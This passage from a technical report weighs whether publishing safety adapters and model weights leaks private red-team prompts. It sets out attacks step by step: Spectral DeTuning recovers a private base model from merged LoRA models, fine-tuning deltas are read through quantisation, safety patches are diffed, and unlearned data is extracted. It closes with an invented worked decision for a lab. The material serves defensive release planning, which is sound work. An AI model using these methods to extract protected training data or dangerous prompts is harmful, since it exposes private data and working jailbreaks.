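| Quantised checkpoint, public base | The delta plus rounding errors | Sampling, comparison with the base, and a rougher reading of the weights |
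| Series of checkpoints | A separate delta for each interval | The same attacks, aimed at one stage of training |
| Access through an interface | Nothing | Ordinary questions, and more if the interface returns probabilities or accepts text without a chat template |

Merging an adapter into its base model hides almost nothing if the base model is public. Keeping the base model private is a better defence, because amplification and the stronger membership tests need to compare the fine-tuned model with its base. Sometimes a related model can replace the base, as it did for the Activation Difference Lens.

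Quantisation stores each weight with fewer bits, often four, to make the model smaller. It isn't a reliable way to hide a fine-tuning delta, even when the rounding is coarser than the changes to the weights. Suppose, as an invented example, that the allowed values are 0.01 apart and a rank-1 delta changes a typical weight by 0.0005. Nobody could detect that change in a single weight, but the delta follows one pattern across the whole matrix, while the rounding errors are close to random. In a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, the largest singular value of the errors would be about 0.4 if they were independent, and the delta's would be about 2. An outsider who subtracted the public base could therefore still find the delta's direction.

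A series of checkpoints lets an outsider isolate the effect of one dataset, and a very dense series could make gradient inversion possible again. Offering the model through an interface lets the developer filter answers, log suspicious use and replace the model, whereas nobody can recall weights once they are published.

### Recovering a private base model

A private base may stop protecting the delta once the developer publishes several models made from it. Horwitz, Kahana and Hoshen (2024), in *Recovering the Pre-Fine-Tuning Weights of Generative Models*, showed how to reconstruct the base from a handful of merged LoRA models. Their method, Spectral DeTuning, needs no data and never runs the models. It treats each model's weight matrix as a shared base matrix plus a low-rank delta:

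W′ᵢ = W + Mᵢ

The attacker has only the matrices W′ᵢ and handles each layer separately:

1. Average the models' matrices to get a first guess at W.
2. Subtract the guess from each model's matrix, and use SVD to keep only the r strongest directions of the difference. This gives an estimate of each delta.
3. Subtract each estimated delta from its model's matrix, and average the results to get a better guess at W.
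4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the guess settles.

The method works better if it starts with a low rank and raises it gradually. With this approach, over 95% of layers in the image generator Stable Diffusion converged to high precision, compared with under 40% when the rank was fixed.

Two merged models aren't enough to determine the base weights. Suppose they differ in just two entries of a matrix, which lie in different rows and columns. The first model is 2 higher in one entry and 3 lower in the other. Training may have added 2 to the first model and 3 to the second, or it may have subtracted 3 from the first and 2 from the second. Both explanations need only rank-1 deltas, but they imply different base weights. A third model whose training changed some other entry would show which explanation is right, because it still has the base model's values in these two.

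Real deltas overlap and have higher ranks, so the attack needs more models. The table gives the paper's error measure as a typical error per weight.

| Model and fine-tuning | Merged models used | Distance of one fine-tuned model from the base | Error after recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vision transformer, image classification | 5 | 5 × 10⁻³ | 1 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Stable Diffusion, personal styles and subjects | 5 | 3 × 10⁻⁴ | 1 × 10⁻⁹ |
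| Mistral-7B, supervised fine-tuning | 12 | 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 6 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Mistral-7B, DPO | 8 | 1 × 10⁻⁵ | 1 × 10⁻¹¹ |

The weights recovered from the preference-trained Mistral models were about a million times closer to the base model's weights than those of any one fine-tuned model, and they produced responses very similar to the base model's. The attack can take under five minutes on a cluster of desktop graphics cards. It also worked on Stable Diffusion adapters from a public marketplace, which were not made for the experiment.

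An attacker who doesn't know the adapters' ranks can estimate them by comparing the models. The difference between the weights of two models fine-tuned from the same base has a rank no higher than the sum of their deltas' ranks. Horwitz and colleagues combined this limit for every pair and estimated the ranks correctly in hundreds of tests. They could also spot a model made from a different base, because its difference from the others had full rank.

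Many checkpoints use bfloat16, a 16-bit format whose rounding can change a weight near 0.01 by up to 0.00003, more than the typical change from DPO in the table. An attacker with such files couldn't reach the precision shown, though the strongest directions of each delta might still stand out, as they do after quantisation.

Once attackers have the base, they can subtract it from each model and study the deltas as if the developer had published the adapters. But the method recovers only what the models share. Suppose a lab makes eight specialised versions of a chat model. If it does the safety training first and builds all eight versions on the result, the attack recovers the safety-trained model but doesn't separate out the safety delta. If only one version has the safety adapter merged in, the attack exposes that adapter's delta. This follows from the method, but the paper did not test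 it.

Horwitz and colleagues studied only LoRA and expect fully fine-tuned models to be the hardest case. They knew of no defence and, as of 2024, of no foundation model released in several versions, each aligned with LoRA.

### Why a narrow patch can point to the flaw

Attackers often compare software before and after a security update to find the flaw it fixes, so they can exploit it on computers that haven't installed the update. A published safety patch for a model allows a similar comparison. The more specific the patch, the fewer unrelated changes there are to obscure what it fixes.

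For language models this is still mostly an analogy, because none of the experiments so far recovered an undisclosed flaw from a vendor's real safety patch. The nearest evidence comes from *Unlearned but Not Forgotten* (2025), which studies exact unlearning, where the developer produces a model that was never trained on certain texts. An outsider who kept the old model can combine the two models' predictions:

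log q(x) ≈ w log p_before(x) − (w − 1) log p_after(x)

Here q approximates the distribution of the removed texts, and w sets the strength. This is the earlier amplification formula with w = 1 + β. Combining the two models made the removed texts easier to extract, so removing data to protect it can expose it to anyone who has both versions. However, the old model in this experiment had been trained on the removed texts, while an unpatched model may never have seen the attack that a patch blocks.

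A safety patch's weight delta is harder to read than the changed code in a software update, particularly if the developer masked the prompts. But people can keep running old open models indefinitely, so the exposure may never end. A safety patch may also block only attacks that resemble its training examples, in which case a hint about its subject could help attackers against patched copies too.

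How specific a patch is matters more than its size. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) describes a rank-1 patch with very little to reveal about individual prompts. It extracts one direction v from an aligned chat model's internal states, in one version by averaging them over a set of prompts, and changes the weights by

ΔW = λv(vᵀW)

The patch changes a layer's output from y to y + λ(v·y)v, which strengthens the part of the output that already lies along the safety direction v. An outsider could learn that the patch restores refusals in general, but an average over many prompts reveals little about the wording of any one of them.

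The patches by Arif and colleagues are also fairly broad, covering toxicity, bias and harmful requests. They are designed to be combined, so a vendor could ship each fix separately. For an undisclosed flaw, a vendor would do better to protect its hosted models first and then include the fix in a larger release with many other changes. Anyone who receives a safety change as a separate file can also leave it off.

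### Reasons to publish and current practice

Publishing weights lets outsiders audit the safety training itself. With only a hosted model, they may not be able to tell whether a refusal comes from the weights or from a filter around the model. Publication also lets other researchers reproduce results and test whether they hold under new attacks.

Other developers can also benefit. Fine-tuning a chat model for a new purpose can weaken its refusals, and *Safety Direction Adapter* describes a patch meant to restore them. The patch is extracted once and can then be added to any fine-tuned model with the same base architecture.

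Developers differ in what they publish. The Allen Institute for AI publishes the weights and post-training data for its OLMo models, including safety data. Meta published Llama 3's weights but kept its post-training data private. In 2022, Anthropic published nearly 39,000 red-team attacks but not the weights of the attacked models. The HARC and Meta-SecAlign adapters were trained on public data, so releasing them avoids the problem of exposing private data.

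Developers seldom explain in detail why they withhold safety data. OpenAI has warned about information hazards, which is a safety reason. The commercial reason comes from a research paper by Barbero and colleagues, not from a developer's announcement about a particular release.

### When transcripts contain personal data

Red-team transcripts may include real names, addresses or medical details. If outsiders can recover these from a model, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to the model as well as to the transcripts.

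In Opinion 28/2024, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB, 2024), which brings together the EU's data-protection authorities, set a two-part test for whether a model is anonymous. For every person in the training data, there must be only an insignificant likelihood that someone could extract their personal data from the weights or obtain it through queries, even by accident. The test covers all means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use.

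Authorities may expect more testing for a public model than for one that only employees can use. Passing the tests is limited evidence, because a model that resists known attacks may still be vulnerable to others.

EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), adopted as a draft in July, describe a useful way to test whether an inference about a person depends on that person's data. A developer can produce one version with the person's records and another without them. An inference that works only on the version with the records relies on the person's data, while one that works equally well on both comes from general knowledge or from patterns in the wider population. Control models in memorisation research and the definition of differential privacy are based on the same logic.

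An attack that identifies just one person can be enough to fail the test. But the EDPB guidelines don't count an attack as effective if the attacker correctly infers one employee's salary without knowing whose it is. By the same reasoning, a LoRAcle that produces six names, one of them real, might not identify anyone unless the attacker can check the names. A licence that forbids extraction offers little protection, because the EDPB treats contracts only as a supplement to technical measures. It also expects AI agents to make attacks cheaper and recommends repeating the assessment over time.

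The rules are not final. The consultation ran until 30 October, according to Inside Privacy's *EDPB publishes draft guidelines on anonymisation* (2026). Separately, White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* (2026) reports that EU governments want to keep the GDPR's existing definition of personal data in a wider reform. The European Parliament had not yet agreed its position when the article appeared in October.

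CNIL, France's data-protection authority, offers more practical advice. Its *Analysing the status of an AI model with regard to the GDPR* (2026) treats fine-tuning on personal data as a warning sign, along with duplicates and rare records, and recommends starting with the easiest attacks. If one succeeds on any type of data, the developer can either assume that the other types are equally exposed or keep testing to see whether the fine-tuning data is safer. CNIL's *PANAME* describes an 18-month project to build a shared library of such tests, at least part of which may be open source.

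If someone extracts personal data after release, the developer may have to notify CNIL within 72 hours. CNIL can require the developer to retrain or remove the model, but that would not delete copies people have already downloaded.

### A worked decision

Suppose a lab has 5,000 private red-team prompts and wants to publish a safety adapter for a public base model. Most are ordinary requests for scams or malware. Reviewers judge 200 to be dangerous in themselves because they are jailbreaks that still work on other models or contain harmful technical details. All the results below are invented.

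The lab removes personal details from every prompt and masks the prompts in training. It trains full adapters on all 5,000 prompts and reduced adapters on 4,800 of them, with the same settings and number of steps. It trains three of each with different random seeds, because some differences between full and reduced adapters will come from chance.

The 200 dangerous prompts may not be worth using in training. To find out, testers write new variants of them that no adapter was trained on. If the reduced adapters refuse these almost as often as the full ones do, the lab can publish a reduced adapter, because no attack on its weights can recover a prompt that wasn't used to train it. But if the full adapters refuse 95% of the variants and the reduced ones only 80%, the 200 prompts clearly help, and the lab has to measure how much the full adapters reveal about them.

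It writes 100 harmless marker prompts in a similar style, each with a random six-digit code. It adds 50 to the training data of a test copy of the full adapter and keeps the other 50 as controls. For each marker, it ranks the million possible codes by how much the adapter raises their probability. A code that the adapter hasn't memorised has a 0.1% chance of reaching the top 1,000. The chance of at least three of the 50 added codes doing so by luck is about one in 50,000.

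A clean result is much weaker evidence. If the attacks recover none of the 50 markers, the true recovery rate could still be as high as 5.8% at 95% confidence, or about 12 of the 200 dangerous prompts. The lab would need around 600 markers to rule out a rate of one in 200, and adding that many would noticeably change the training data. Even then, the result would apply to the real prompts only if the markers were as easy to memorise.

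The lab then runs the published attacks on both kinds of adapter: sampling from the opening of the user's turn, amplification in both directions, the Activation Difference Lens, membership tests, and a LoRAcle if one exists for the base model. The people who interpret the results haven't seen the 200 prompts, so they can't read those prompts into vague output.

| Result | Full adapter | Reduced adapter |
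|---|---|---|
| Samples close in meaning to a dangerous prompt, per million | 14 | 11 |
| Amplified texts with one unusual cover story, per 1,000 | 40 | 0 |
| Marker codes recovered, out of 50 | 0 | Not tested |

The sampling result is no cause for concern, because the reduced adapter produced nearly as many close matches without being trained on the prompts. But the cover story, which appeared in 30 of the dangerous prompts, did leak, and an outsider could now write a working paraphrase. The markers did not reveal this leak because each code appeared only once, so the lab should also have planted some details that recur across many prompts.

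The lab should publish a reduced adapter and could offer the full one through an interface. That interface shouldn't return probabilities, because an outsider could use them to amplify the difference between the hosted and published models, which comes largely from the 200 dangerous prompts. Publishing the full adapter later as an update would create the same problem.

If the lab wants the extra safety in the public version, it could keep one prompt with the cover story, delete the other 29, and repeat the tests. Differential privacy is another option, though it reduces performance somewhat. *Revisiting the Past* (2025) proposes using a checkpoint from before the model saw certain data to estimate and reverse that data's effect. This could help when retraining a full model is too expensive, but retraining a small adapter without the 200 prompts is simpler and removes their influence completely.

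The decision would be harder if the attacks had found no difference between the adapters. Publishing the full adapter would make every model built with it safer, but a future attack might still recover the prompts. If the prompts contain technical details that will stay dangerous for years, the lab should keep the full adapter private. If they are jailbreaks that other developers are likely to block soon, the 15-point gain in refusals could justify publishing the full adapter.
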